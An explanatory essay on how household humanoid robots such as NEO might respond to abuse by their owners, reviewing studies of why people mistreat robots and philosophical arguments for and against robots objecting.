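# How Household Robots Should Respond to Degrading or Abusive Treatment by Their Owners

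## What counts as mistreating a household robot

Robot mistreatment is behaviour towards a robot that people would call abusive if its target were a person or an animal. It includes insults, threats, sexual harassment, humiliation, persistent obstruction and violence. Most researchers call it "robot abuse", and they have studied it mainly in public places and laboratories. It now concerns private homes as well, because companies have started to sell humanoid robots that do housework and hold conversations. Each company has to decide how its robot responds when an owner mistreats it.

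Suppose a humanoid robot drops a plate while unloading the dishwasher. Its owner calls it a worthless idiot and kicks it when it bends down to collect the pieces. His six-year-old daughter is watching from the table. Nobody has shown that such a machine can feel a kick, and any damage is to the man's own property. Many people would still find the scene troubling. Some would worry about the man, some about the girl, and a few about the robot.

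Much of the worry rests on the empirical claim that the way someone treats a machine can change how they treat people ("carry-over"). If carry-over is real, a robot that puts up with anything could make life worse for the people around its owner. A robot that objects might help, or it might only anger an already angry owner further.

### Definition and forms

Dražen Brščić and colleagues proposed a working definition in a 2015 study of children who obstructed and hit a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. The definition covers "persistent offensive action, either verbal or nonverbal, or physical violence" if the conduct "violates the robot's role or its human-like (or animal-like) nature". Tan, Vázquez and colleagues adopted it in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), for a laboratory experiment on how onlookers react.

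On the natural reading of this definition, offensive action has to persist before it counts, while a single act of violence is enough, so one kick to a household robot qualifies but one insult may not. The definition also doesn't mention pain. An act qualifies because of what the robot is for or what it resembles, which leaves open whether the robot can suffer.

That definition also leaves out intention. Tan and colleagues used a different test in their questionnaire, defining verbal mistreatment as speech "meant to insult, or belittle another" and physical mistreatment as behaviour meant to damage, insult or belittle. A toddler who hits a robot with a spoon commits physical violence under the first test, but probably not mistreatment under the second, which requires intent.

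The forms of mistreatment overlap, but they raise different problems for a designer.

Verbal mistreatment covers insults, threats and taunts. The actor in the experiment by Tan and colleagues began with remarks such as "stupid toy" and then became more abusive.

Physical mistreatment runs from shoving and shaking to kicks and outright destruction.

Obstruction means repeatedly blocking a robot's path or preventing it from doing its work. In a house, that could be a teenager who shuts the door each time the robot reaches it. But an owner who covers the robot's camera may want privacy.

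Sexual mistreatment includes sexual remarks, demands and groping. Whether a request counts as mistreatment depends partly on the robot's role, since the same request violates the role of a housekeeping robot but not that of a robot sold for sex.

An owner can humiliate a robot without speaking harshly to it or hitting it, for example by ordering it to crawl and bark or to repeat degrading things about itself while guests laugh.

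Some conduct, such as rough play and testing, can look like mistreatment when it isn't. Rough play is the most common example in families. A child who wrestles a soft-bodied robot may be fond of it, and adults often trade insults with friends. Testing a robot's parts until they break isn't abuse either. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), an account of how the company builds its home robot, describes a laboratory where engineers break parts quickly to expose their failures.

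Testing a robot starts to become mistreatment when the tester only wants to see how it reacts. Tan and colleagues, citing earlier field research, note that abuse in public places often starts with curiosity. People block a robot's sensors or hit its bumpers to see what happens, and then they escalate.

Frustration with a fault is harder to classify. Alvy (2026) reports in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* that a humanoid robot wrecked the crockery during the year the historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with it. Swearing at such a robot once over broken plates is roughly like swearing at a printer, but belittling it for weeks is different, even if the plates were the original cause.

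Disposal can also look like mistreatment. An owner may switch a robot off, sell it or send it for recycling without mistreating it, even though recycling leaves it in pieces. People in Philadelphia also left hitchBOT, a robot designed to hitchhike around various countries, in pieces. Their act differs from recycling because of what they were doing and the role the robot had at the time.

All of these distinctions depend on intention, history and tone, which a robot cannot assess well. Tan and colleagues built a system to detect abuse from sudden acceleration, unexpected changes in the position of the robot's head or lifting arm, and a list of curse words. It could not distinguish a wrestling match from an assault. Any response a company builds into a home robot will therefore sometimes affect people who have done nothing wrong, which is a reason against the harsher responses.

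### Home robots on sale in late 2026

NEO, which 1X put on sale in October 2025, is the main example of a humanoid for private buyers. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, set the price at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. The subscription has a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

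NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), about the height of an adult and the weight of a child of nine or ten. Soft polymer padding and a knitted suit cover its body. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a four-hour battery life, two cameras, four microphones, motion sensors, and "ear rings" that signal states such as its battery level or where its attention is. NEO therefore already has the hardware to detect a blow, hear an insult, answer, signal displeasure or leave the room.

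The robot converses using a built-in large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Jang and colleagues also describe a memory feature that lets it recall past conversations and adapt its replies. Unlike earlier voice assistants, it can therefore retain an insult after the exchange ends. A designer could let the way an owner treats the robot one day affect its tone the next.

When NEO lacks a skill, its owner can schedule a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an Expert. According to Merritt, the employee wears a virtual-reality headset and gains access to the robot's body and cameras. In a test for the *Wall Street Journal*, NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously.

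In January, 1X (2026) announced a model, trained on internet video and robot data, that is supposed to let NEO attempt tasks with objects it has not encountered before. Six months later, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

Owners can also pilot NEO remotely, through a phone app and a headset, so the person watching through its cameras may be a stranger doing their job or a member of the family.

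Other companies keep ownership of the robot and charge for its services. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that Tau Robotics offers a humanoid housekeeper for $30 an hour, and that a human operator controlled it remotely when a San Francisco woman tried it. Some machines listed as "home robots" are not available to private buyers. The Gadgeteer reports that Labrador, which makes the assistive robot Retriever Pro, has delivered its first fleets to care providers, and that American consumers cannot buy the two-armed robots Mirokai and Aeo for their homes in 2026.

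Probably few humanoids have reached private homes, though the exact number is uncertain. 1X took 10,000 bookings for NEO in five days, but a booking requires only a $200 deposit. At the end of April 2026, the company was prioritizing its own staff, who were testing the robots at home, and it promised the first customer deliveries by the end of the year. Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*.

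Humanoids as a whole are much more common than that. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Claims about how owners will treat a humanoid at home are therefore still forecasts, based on what people have done to voice assistants and to other robots in other places.

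### How a home differs from a mall or a laboratory

Abuse by an owner differs most obviously in ownership from the cases Tan and colleagues open with. They describe a man who kicked and damaged a robot in a Japanese store, another who knocked over a security robot in Silicon Valley, and the attack on hitchBOT. Each robot belonged to someone else, so property law already gave a reason to object.

A buyer who pays $20,000 for NEO gets full ownership, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, and may damage it much as he may damage his own furniture. Subscribers and people who hire the robot by the hour have less right to damage it, since it presumably still belongs to the company. A company that wants its robot to object to mistreatment also has to consider that a customer can respond to a lecture by switching the robot off, returning it or choosing another brand.

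Owners also spend much longer with a household robot than people spend with robots in experiments or public places. A session in the experiment by Tan and colleagues lasted about 40 minutes, and a shopper may pass a mall robot only once. The shortest NEO subscription lasts six months, and an owner may keep the robot for years. Over that time, a response can become less effective with repetition, or an owner can learn to provoke it for amusement. A short experiment can show whether a rebuke startles someone, but not how its effect changes after many repetitions.

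Homes also lack outsiders. In the mall, Brščić and colleagues found that a robot had trouble talking children out of abusing it, so they developed a strategy for it to escape by moving closer to nearby adults. This works only if those adults aren't the abusers. At home, the nearest adult may be the one kicking the robot, and the onlookers may be children or a dependent parent who cannot easily intervene or leave. An unseen outsider may sometimes be present, though, if a remote operator is controlling the robot.

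### Why a machine can seem like someone

The worry that mistreating robots could carry over to how people treat others depends on people responding to robots as though someone were there, which is why kicking a dustbin doesn't raise the same worry. Researchers describe this response with three related ideas.

Anthropomorphism is seeing human traits in something that is not human, as when an owner says that the vacuum cleaner is sulking. Mind attribution is narrower, and refers to the degree to which a person credits a robot with thought or feeling. People can attribute one without the other. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), respondents who compared the minds of various characters credited a sociable robot with some capacity to plan and act but almost no capacity to feel. An owner who sees NEO this way might think it clever enough to deserve an insult but unable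 to be hurt by one.

The remaining idea is that people apply social rules to machines without believing anything about the machine's mind. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber argued for this in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994). In one experiment, people worked with a computer tutor and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as people soften their criticism when speaking to the person concerned. The participants were experienced computer users who knew that the machine had no feelings. Nass, Steuer and Tauber concluded that people follow social habits automatically when a machine gives the right cues, such as language and turn-taking.

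This finding may not fully apply today. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect. She thinks people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. If she is right, an owner might treat NEO like a person in the first month and like an appliance by the third year, and carry-over might fade too. But unlike a desktop computer, a robot can walk, remember a conversation and turn its head towards a speaker, and seeing such cues every day may keep people responding to it socially.

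How much of a mind people attribute to a robot does not reliably predict how they will treat it. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research that found people are less likely to break a robot that seems intelligent. They also mention children who bullied a robot even though they believed it could feel pain or stress. A more lifelike robot may therefore discourage some mistreatment, but the mistreatment that remains is closer to practicing cruelty to a person. Designers cannot assume that making a robot act more human will protect anyone.

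### Who might be harmed, and what the robot could do

Mistreating a household robot may harm the owner if contempt for the robot becomes a habit that shapes his character. It may frighten onlookers, especially children, or teach them that this is how to treat whoever does the housework. A remote operator may have to hear the insults and see the blows. The robot itself might be harmed if it has experiences, which is unproven.

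The robot's simplest option is to carry on as if the owner had not spoken to it or struck it. The alternatives range from mild to severe, and a designer can combine them.

- In redirection, the robot steers the exchange back to a task or another topic.
- In a rebuke, the robot states that the treatment is unacceptable.
- A robot that can walk may move away, out of reach or into another room.
- The robot may show emotion, such as sadness or anger, through its voice, posture or lights.
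- In refusal, the robot declines one particular order and stays available for others.
- In withdrawal, the robot ends the interaction, shuts down, or suspends some or all of its services for a time.
- In reporting, the robot or its maker passes a record of the mistreatment to someone who was not present.

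## Why people mistreat robots

People mistreat robots for different reasons, and a response that stops one person may encourage another. A child may hit a robot to make it flinch, while an owner may shout at it for breaking a plate because they want it to work properly. Researchers have mostly studied these reasons in children at a shopping mall and in volunteers who followed instructions in a laboratory or answered questions online, not in owners at home.

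### Curiosity, enjoyment and peer pressure

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed a robot in a Japanese shopping mall over 13 days and interviewed children who had seriously mistreated it. They obtained usable interviews with 23 children aged five to nine. In the worst cases, according to the team's list as quoted by Improbable Research, children kicked, punched and beat the robot, and bent the joints of its arms and head.

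Most of the children said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Most also thought of it as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) adds peer pressure to the reasons children commonly give.

These answers fit together, since a robot that seems to notice a punch is more fun to provoke than an object that doesn't react. But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had attacked the robot. Many children who left it alone were presumably curious too, so curiosity doesn't explain why only some children attack robots. A six-year-old may also give whatever reason comes to mind when an adult has just stopped them.

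### How children escalate

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) studied how children go from greeting a robot to hitting it. They began with nine children who had seriously abused a robot, and traced each child's behaviour from the first encounter until the child left. From these cases they built a four-stage model in which a child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, abuses it physically and finally abuses it severely.

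They also identified five events, all involving other people, that seemed to push children on to the next stage. They then checked these events against two larger sets of observations, one covering 12 hours and 522 children who visited the area, and the other covering 40 hours and 363 children who had physically abused the robot.

| What the child did next | What other people were doing | Children observed |
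|---|---|---|
| Approached the robot | Other children were present | 522 |
| Abused it mildly | Another child was abusing it mildly | 522 |
| Abused it physically | Another child was abusing it physically | 522 |
| Moved on to more serious abuse | Another child joined in | 363 |
| Moved on to more serious abuse | Others encouraged the child | 363 |

All five events were correlated with escalation, but that doesn't show they caused it. Friends who visit a mall together tend to resemble each other, and a rowdy group might hit a robot no matter who starts. The robot's reaction to the first child could also attract the next one. Researchers could separate these explanations by having an actor start the abuse in front of some children and not others.

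The model still gives designers a reason to act early. Nishiwaki and colleagues tested whether an angry robot could deter a child from blocking its path. They focused on the first abusive act by a single child because, they note, abuse becomes very hard to stop once several children take part.

In a home, the other children might be siblings or party guests. An adult who lives alone has no group to encourage him, unless he is performing for visitors or a camera.

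### Obedience

Some people mistreat a robot because someone tells them to. In *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu adapted the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a person increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. The person was an actor and received no shocks.

Bartneck and Hu repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the actor who pretended to receive electric shocks. The robot sat on a table in front of the participant, wired to a console that set the voltage. As the voltage rose, the robot shook more strongly, begged the participant to stop and refused to continue. If the participant wanted to stop, an experimenter in the room urged them up to three times to go on. All 20 participants, students or employees of a Dutch university, went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

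In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, the learner sat near the participant, 40% of participants gave the maximum shock, and the average final shock was 315 volts. *Punishable AI* (Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) compares the robot result with the better-known 65% from a version with the learner out of sight in another room. The 40% figure is the fairer comparison because the robot was in plain view. In a virtual-reality version by Mel Slater and colleagues, 17 of the 23 participants who could see the virtual learner (74%) gave it the strongest shock, according to Bartneck and Hu, which puts that result between Milgram's 40% and the robot result.

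The comparison with Milgram is rough, since his participants came from another country and generation, and Bartneck and Hu did not test a human learner. People may also doubt that a shock does anything to a robot. But Bartneck and Hu's participants showed compassion for the robot, and the experimenter's urging was always enough to make them continue. A person can therefore mistreat a robot without any hostility towards it. At home, an owner might tell his daughter or a guest to kick the robot for a laugh.

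### Perceived intelligence

Bartneck and Hu then asked 25 design students to destroy a robot with a hammer. The robot was a cheap crawling toy that moved towards light. For some students, both of its light sensors worked well, so it followed a flashlight easily. For the others, one sensor was much less sensitive, and the robot kept veering to one side.

After each student had played with the robot for three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter gave the student the hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its "genes" to later robots.

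The students hit the "stupid" robot about three times as often as the "smart" one. This suggests that people are more likely to abuse a robot that seems incompetent, which would put clumsy early home robots at greater risk. But the groups were small, the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the final level of damage did not differ significantly between the robots.

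The number of blows is also hard to interpret. One student might hit a clever robot once, very hard, to spare it suffering, while another might tap a stupid one repeatedly to limit the damage. Bartneck and Hu also wanted to measure how long people hesitated, but the camera failed to record sound for two-thirds of the participants.

In the few usable recordings, almost all the students giggled or laughed as they destroyed the robot. Bartneck and Hu thought the laughter was nervous, because Milgram's participants had reacted similarly and several students said they felt bad about killing the robot. A home robot that used laughter to judge whether someone was enjoying cruelty could easily be wrong.

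Price might also explain part of the result, since people hesitate to break something that looks expensive. NEO's price gives its owner a strong reason not to hit it with a hammer, but he can insult it without losing any money.

### Mind attribution and power

People who bully others often come to see their victims as less capable of thought and feeling, which makes the bullying easier to justify. Psychologists call this dehumanization. *Mindless Robots Get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) tested whether something similar happens with robots by measuring how aggressively participants spoke to virtual robots that varied in how human-like they were.

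Participants responded more aggressively when they attributed less mind to the robot. The robot's human likeness did not predict aggression by itself. An owner might therefore abuse a humanlike robot if he is convinced that it has no mind.

Keijsers and Bartneck also used a short exercise to make some participants feel powerful. These participants attributed no less mind to the robot, and they abused the less human-like robot significantly less. Keijsers and Bartneck had expected them to attribute less mind to the robot, because research on how people treat each other had found that feeling powerful leads people to attribute less mind to others.

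This matters for homes because an owner has almost complete power over a robot, including the power to switch it off or sell it. If feeling powerful made people abusive, owning a robot would create a constant risk of abuse. The experiment does not support that worry, although a brief exercise is a poor test of how people behave after years of owning an obedient robot. Perhaps people who already feel in charge have less need to assert their power over a machine.

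Mistreating a robot may also lead people to deny that it has a mind, because someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive to decide that it has none. Making a robot seem to have more of a mind may therefore do little to protect it. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) found that people who explicitly attributed a mind to a robot were no less likely to mistreat it.

Harming a robot can lead people to attribute either more or less of a mind to it. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which 429 and 677 participants read about a robot called George and his caretaker, Dr Richardson. In one version of the story in the first experiment, Dr Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits. In another, he stabbed George's sensors with a scalpel because he envied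 the robot's creator.

Reading about the stabbing made people slightly more willing to believe that George could feel pain. In the second experiment, for example, the average rating for the version of George that could detect and show emotions rose from 2.14 to 2.73 on a seven-point scale. Most people still disagreed that he could feel anything.

People who gave higher pain ratings also credited George with more mind in general, so the stabbing indirectly raised his perceived mind by 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. But when Wieringa and colleagues compared people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing credited him with less mind, by 0.18 and 0.21 points. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the stabbing made no detectable overall difference to how much mind people saw in him.

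Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may react automatically to a victim and then persuade themselves that there isn't one, but their data cannot confirm this. The participants also only read about the harm, and an owner who has kicked a robot has more to justify than a reader does.

### Frustration and punishment as feedback

Much mistreatment in homes will probably start with a mistake by the robot. An angry owner may see shouting or a slap as a way to teach it. Rossmy and colleagues explored how far people would go in punishing a robot to teach it, using a six-legged, insect-like robot. They told 20 participants, nearly all of them students, that the robot was learning to walk along a marked path and that they should punish it whenever it strayed.

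The participants scolded the robot in the first two rounds and shone a flashlight at its "eyes" in the next two. After that, they had to break off one of its legs in each round. The robot trembled when they shone the light at it or broke off a leg, but it moved at random and so never learned anything.

Video survived for 19 participants, all of whom scolded and dazzled the robot. Three hesitated so much over the first leg that the experimenter stopped. The other 16 continued until the robot no longer worked.

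Many participants were uncomfortable at first, but this faded quickly. During the first scolding 68% laughed nervously, compared with 21% during the second. The average scolding also grew from 94 to 114 characters, and the average dazzling from 7.7 to 12.5 seconds. People may get used to punishing a robot within minutes, or the participants may have understood the task better the second time.

Some participants believed that the punishment was working. Six thought the robot had improved after scolding and ten after dazzling, even though its movements were random. An owner who slaps a robot for dropping a plate could easily make the same mistake if it carries the next one safely.

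Two participants said that dazzling the robot with light made them feel powerful, and one of them linked this feeling to the robot's resistance. Others felt sorry for the robot when it wriggled. The same display of distress can discourage some people from mistreating a robot but make it more rewarding for others.

Five participants worried that punishing robots could affect how people treat each other, but their worry doesn't show that it does.

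The study's main weakness is that nobody was really frustrated. The participants punished the robot because the experimenter asked them to, and they had no chores waiting. Rossmy and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when a robot annoys them, and propose studying owners whose robot vacuums clean poorly.

### Personality

Some people may mistreat robots because they mistreat everyone. Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, studied this on Twitter, where two humanlike robots, Bina48 and Sophia, had accounts. They selected 20 users who had sent one of the robots an abusive message and 20 who had sent a non-abusive one. They then collected each user's 25 tweets before that message and the 25 after it, for a total of 2,000.

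Users who had abused a robot were also more abusive in their other tweets. On average, 15% of those tweets contained abuse, compared with 3% for the other users. This is a large difference (Cohen's d = 1.07), although the definition of abuse was broad and included sexist remarks and calling the robot stupid.

The result cannot show that robots make people more abusive. Strait and colleagues picked users by what they had already said to a robot and didn't assign anyone to abuse one, so the groups may well have differed before they wrote to Bina48 or Sophia. Half of the tweets also came before the message to the robot, so it cannot have caused them. Because Strait and colleagues combined the earlier and later tweets into one rate per user, the rate doesn't show whether anyone became more abusive afterwards.

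Strait and colleagues offer two explanations for the correlation. The abusive users may have had antisocial personalities, or they may have been in a bad mood and lashed out at people and robots alike. Either could be true without mistreatment of robots carrying over to people, but carry-over is still possible, since a hostile person could become more hostile with practice. To test for it, researchers have to randomly assign people to mistreat a machine or treat it normally, then measure how they treat other people.

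People readily judge a person's character by how they treat robots. In both experiments by Wieringa and colleagues, participants rated Dr Richardson as much less kind and helpful in general when he stabbed the robot George than when he oiled it. The Twitter data give some support for judging groups this way, but much less for judging individuals. Abusive users varied so widely in how much other abuse they posted that some probably posted little.

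How people treat a robot also depends on their circumstances. Strait and colleagues describe earlier research in hospitals, where some staff locked a delivery robot away when they could, while others used it to make their day more efficient. This may be because the robot helped in some jobs and got in the way in others.

### What each cause implies for the robot's response

If someone mistreats a robot out of curiosity, the robot should give a boring response. A robot that squeals, stumbles theatrically or tells a new joke after every kick gives a child a reason to kick it again. A short reply that stays the same each time is less entertaining. But a very flat response could also make the robot seem mindless, and Keijsers and Bartneck found more aggression towards robots to which people attributed less mind. A brief reply that shows the robot has noticed may be a reasonable compromise, though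 this is a guess.

When several children are present, the timing of the robot's response probably matters more than its wording. The robot should respond to the first shove, before other children join in, and could call a parent if one is nearby. Its first response should be mild, in case the shove was only play.

Pleading is unlikely to help when someone is following orders, because none of Bartneck and Hu's participants stopped for good when the robot begged. The robot may do better to address whoever is giving the orders. If a father tells his daughter to kick the robot, lecturing the daughter blames the person with less power.

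The studies of intelligence and mind attribution are less useful to designers. Making the robot more competent is worthwhile anyway, and may make owners less likely to mistreat it out of frustration. Making it claim to suffer is riskier, because people who have harmed a robot may respond by denying that it has a mind.

A frustrated owner needs a better way to correct the robot. The robot could redirect the owner by admitting the mistake, stopping the task and asking what to do differently. It should also respond to a calm correction at least as well as to a shout, because owners will learn to yell if the robot works more carefully only after they yell at it.

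If an owner is hostile to everyone, even a well-chosen reply from the robot will probably change little, and its priority should be to avoid making things worse for the other people in the home. If he is only in a bad mood, it may be enough for the robot to pause. The robot cannot easily tell from a single outburst which is the case, and it should not treat an insult to itself as proof that the owner abuses his family.

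## Moral arguments for and against objecting to mistreatment

A person can think it wrong to kick a household robot without believing that the robot feels anything. The best-known argument for this view, the indirect argument, is that kicking the robot is wrong because of what it does to people. Other arguments are based on the owner's character, what the robot represents, or the chance that it has interests of its own. A company that wants its robot to object to mistreatment needs at least one of these arguments to succeed, as well as a reason why the robot should be the one to object.

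### The indirect argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People respond to lifelike robots as if they were alive. (Empirical)
2. The way people behave towards lifelike things shapes their habits. (Empirical)
3. Those habits affect how they treat other people. (Empirical)
4. People should avoid conduct that makes them more likely to treat others badly. (Moral)
5. So people should avoid mistreating lifelike robots, and others have a reason to discourage it.

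Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reduces the empirical premises to the claim that people who regularly treat such robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly. Because the claim is about regular mistreatment, the argument barely applies to a single kick over a broken plate.

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued this way about animals in the eighteenth century. He thought people have duties only to beings that can reason, so they owe a dog nothing, even though it feels pain. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man damages his own humanity, and someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

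Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at MIT, brought the argument to robots. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), she asked whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could lead to limited legal protection for them, modeled on animal abuse laws. In a talk that Zuckerman describes in *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (2013), she quoted Kant's remark and added that some American states look into possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in the same household.

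That practice treats cruelty to animals as a warning sign of cruelty to people, while Kant thought it was a cause. If a man hits both the dog and the child because he has a violent temper, protecting the dog does nothing for the child. The indirect argument therefore applies to robots only if mistreating them makes their owners treat people worse.

The first premise has the most support. Darling ran workshops in which groups played with Pleos, toy robot dinosaurs, for about 45 minutes. According to Flattery, the participants were uncomfortable when she told them to punish the toys, and everyone refused her instruction to destroy them. In Built In's *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, Darling recalls feeling distressed when she saw a Pleo dangling in the air, although she knew exactly how it was programmed to react.

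Others have gone ahead and damaged robots, including most of the participants whom Rossmy and colleagues told to break off a robot's legs. This doesn't refute the first premise, because someone can feel sorry for a robot and break it anyway. The indirect argument treats that case as dangerous because, according to Flattery, people who keep suppressing their sympathy for a robot may weaken the same reaction they rely on to treat each other decently.

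The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that people know robots feel nothing. On her view, someone who smashes robots gets used to smashing things he believes cannot suffer, and has no reason to extend the habit to things he believes can. Flattery replies that moral reactions depend more on what people see than on what they believe. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of an employee kicking Spot, its four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. Viewers protested even though nobody thought Spot could suffer.

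The reply shows that the reaction occurs, but not that overriding the reaction weakens it everywhere. Surgeons get used to cutting into people without becoming more willing to stab anyone, so a habit can stay confined to one setting. Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans. The second and third premises therefore depend on experiments, and a defender of the argument has to accept that the results could refute those premises.

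### Cruelty as a vice

Virtue ethicists, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, consider what an act shows about a person's character and how it shapes that character. They can criticize an owner who abuses a robot without predicting how he will treat anyone else.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, quoted in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, writes that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because the activity develops none of the traits that make a good human life. Her argument concerns how someone spends years, so it applies better to a long campaign of humiliation than to an outburst. It also counts against many harmless pastimes that don't develop those traits either.

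In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is enough to show the vice, even if it never affects a person or an animal. He prefers this argument partly because he expects one that depends on behavioural effects to persuade only people who already agree. The dispute over whether violent or sexist media change behaviour has already split scholars and the public into two camps that scorn each other.

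Sparrow doesn't think kindness to robots shows virtue in the way that cruelty to them can show vice. He argues that someone who pats a robot dog every day and speaks to it gently is not showing real kindness, because kindness aims to benefit someone and the robot cannot benefit. Virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, whereas a person can be vicious even while badly mistaken. He compares attempted murder, which people judge nearly as harshly as murder, with a hopeless attempt to help, which earns much less credit than real help. He allows an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a living creature.

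Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, rejects the asymmetry. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021), he disputes Sparrow's account of how virtue relates to practical wisdom. He points out that vice also takes practical knowledge, since a person who sets out to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable.

If Sparrow is right, a company has some reason to make a robot that discourages cruelty, but it cannot claim to make owners virtuous by having the robot reward them for saying please. Sparrow accepts that the company could make this claim if kindness to robots turned out to make people kinder to each other.

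Motive is a bigger problem for the virtue argument than the asymmetry is. A robot can detect a blow far more easily than it can detect cruelty. Sparrow's clearest cases involve people acting from pleasure or rage, but an owner who slaps the robot because he thinks it will learn may feel neither. Several of the students who hit Bartneck and Hu's robot with a hammer felt bad about it.

Coeckelbergh (2020) also criticizes virtue ethicists for focusing on individuals and paying too little attention to time and the body. These omissions matter in a home, where an owner may shove a robot repeatedly for years and the rest of the family helps decide what counts as normal.

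Ordinary people already reason in these terms. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants who discussed the abuse of a less lifelike robot argued about property and whether the robot could feel. When the robot was more lifelike, they talked about the abuser's character and the people he might hurt next. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues showed 201 people videos of someone physically mistreating a spider-like, two-footed or humanoid robot. Whether participants gave the robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was, while their wider moral outlook shaped their reasons. People who scored low on a measure of progressivism tended to judge character, and those who scored high thought more about the future. These findings suggest that a humanoid's owner will find the arguments familiar, but they don't show that the arguments are sound.

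### What the robot represents

Suppose a man owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is polite to the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow, who invented the example, expects many people to call this racist as well as wrong. The robots feel nothing and belong to the man, so what they represent must explain that judgment.

The expressive argument for objecting is that a person who degrades a figure that stands for a group endorses contempt for that group. This applies especially to household robots because they do the work of servants, and a company may also give them a woman's name or voice. An owner who makes such a robot call itself a stupid girl in front of his guests expresses contempt for women, whether or not he goes on to treat any woman worse.

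Sparrow uses another case to show that mistreating a robot can be wrong even without an audience. He imagines that your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Most people would think this wrong even if you never found out. He adds that the distress you would feel if you found out can't be the whole explanation, because it would make little sense to be so upset by something harmless.

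How people talk about robots can carry a similar meaning. *Robot Rights?* (2020) argues against both giving robots rights and calling them slaves. It compares the robot to the actor in Milgram's obedience experiments. The actor suffered no injustice from the fake shocks, but as the participants experienced it, they had seriously harmed someone. By the same reasoning, a person who treats a robot as a slave takes on the role of a slave owner, even though the robot, like the actor, is not a victim.

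The expressive ground would still hold if experiments found no carry-over, but it applies to some kinds of mistreatment more than others. Calling a box-shaped robot a useless heap of junk demeans nobody, while a sexist slur aimed at a robot with a woman's voice probably demeans women. A robot that objected on this ground would respond to the content of an insult more than to its volume. It would also have much less reason to object to a kick, unless the kick was part of a performance like the one with the butlers.

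### The chance that the robot has interests

The precautionary argument, unlike the earlier ones, does not rest on the assumption that mistreatment leaves the robot itself unharmed. If there is a real chance that the robot's AI has interests, and avoiding mistreatment is only a small burden, people should avoid it because they might be wronging the AI. Anthropic has given a similar reason for letting some of its chatbots end abusive conversations.

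John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, defends a stronger position in *Are robots like animals?* (2019). He argues that because nobody can directly observe another being's experiences, claims about them must rest on evidence everyone can inspect, and that behaviour is the best such evidence. He concludes that people should treat a robot as having moral status if it consistently behaves like a sentient animal and none of its behaviour suggests it isn't sentient. He doesn't say that existing robots meet this standard.

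This test is less reliable for household robots because companies choose much of their behaviour. An engineer could add a whimper in one software update and remove it in the next, and it is hard to believe that the robot's moral status would change each time. A robot that speaks through a language model has also learned from human writing that includes many complaints about ill-treatment, so its own complaints are weaker evidence than a dog's yelp.

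Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 Americans to describe how humans might treat a robot well or badly. They readily imagined wrongs, including damage to the robot's body and corruption of its software. Banks distinguishes these beliefs from the question of whether a robot can be wronged, which a survey cannot answer.

The precautionary argument, that the robot might have interests, is the most speculative, and it may also support different conduct from the other arguments. If anything in a home robot has interests, it is more likely to be the AI that processes conversation than the body. Months of verbal degradation might then matter more than a dent from a kick, though this guess also depends on whether the AI has interests at all.

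### Robots as animals and as tools

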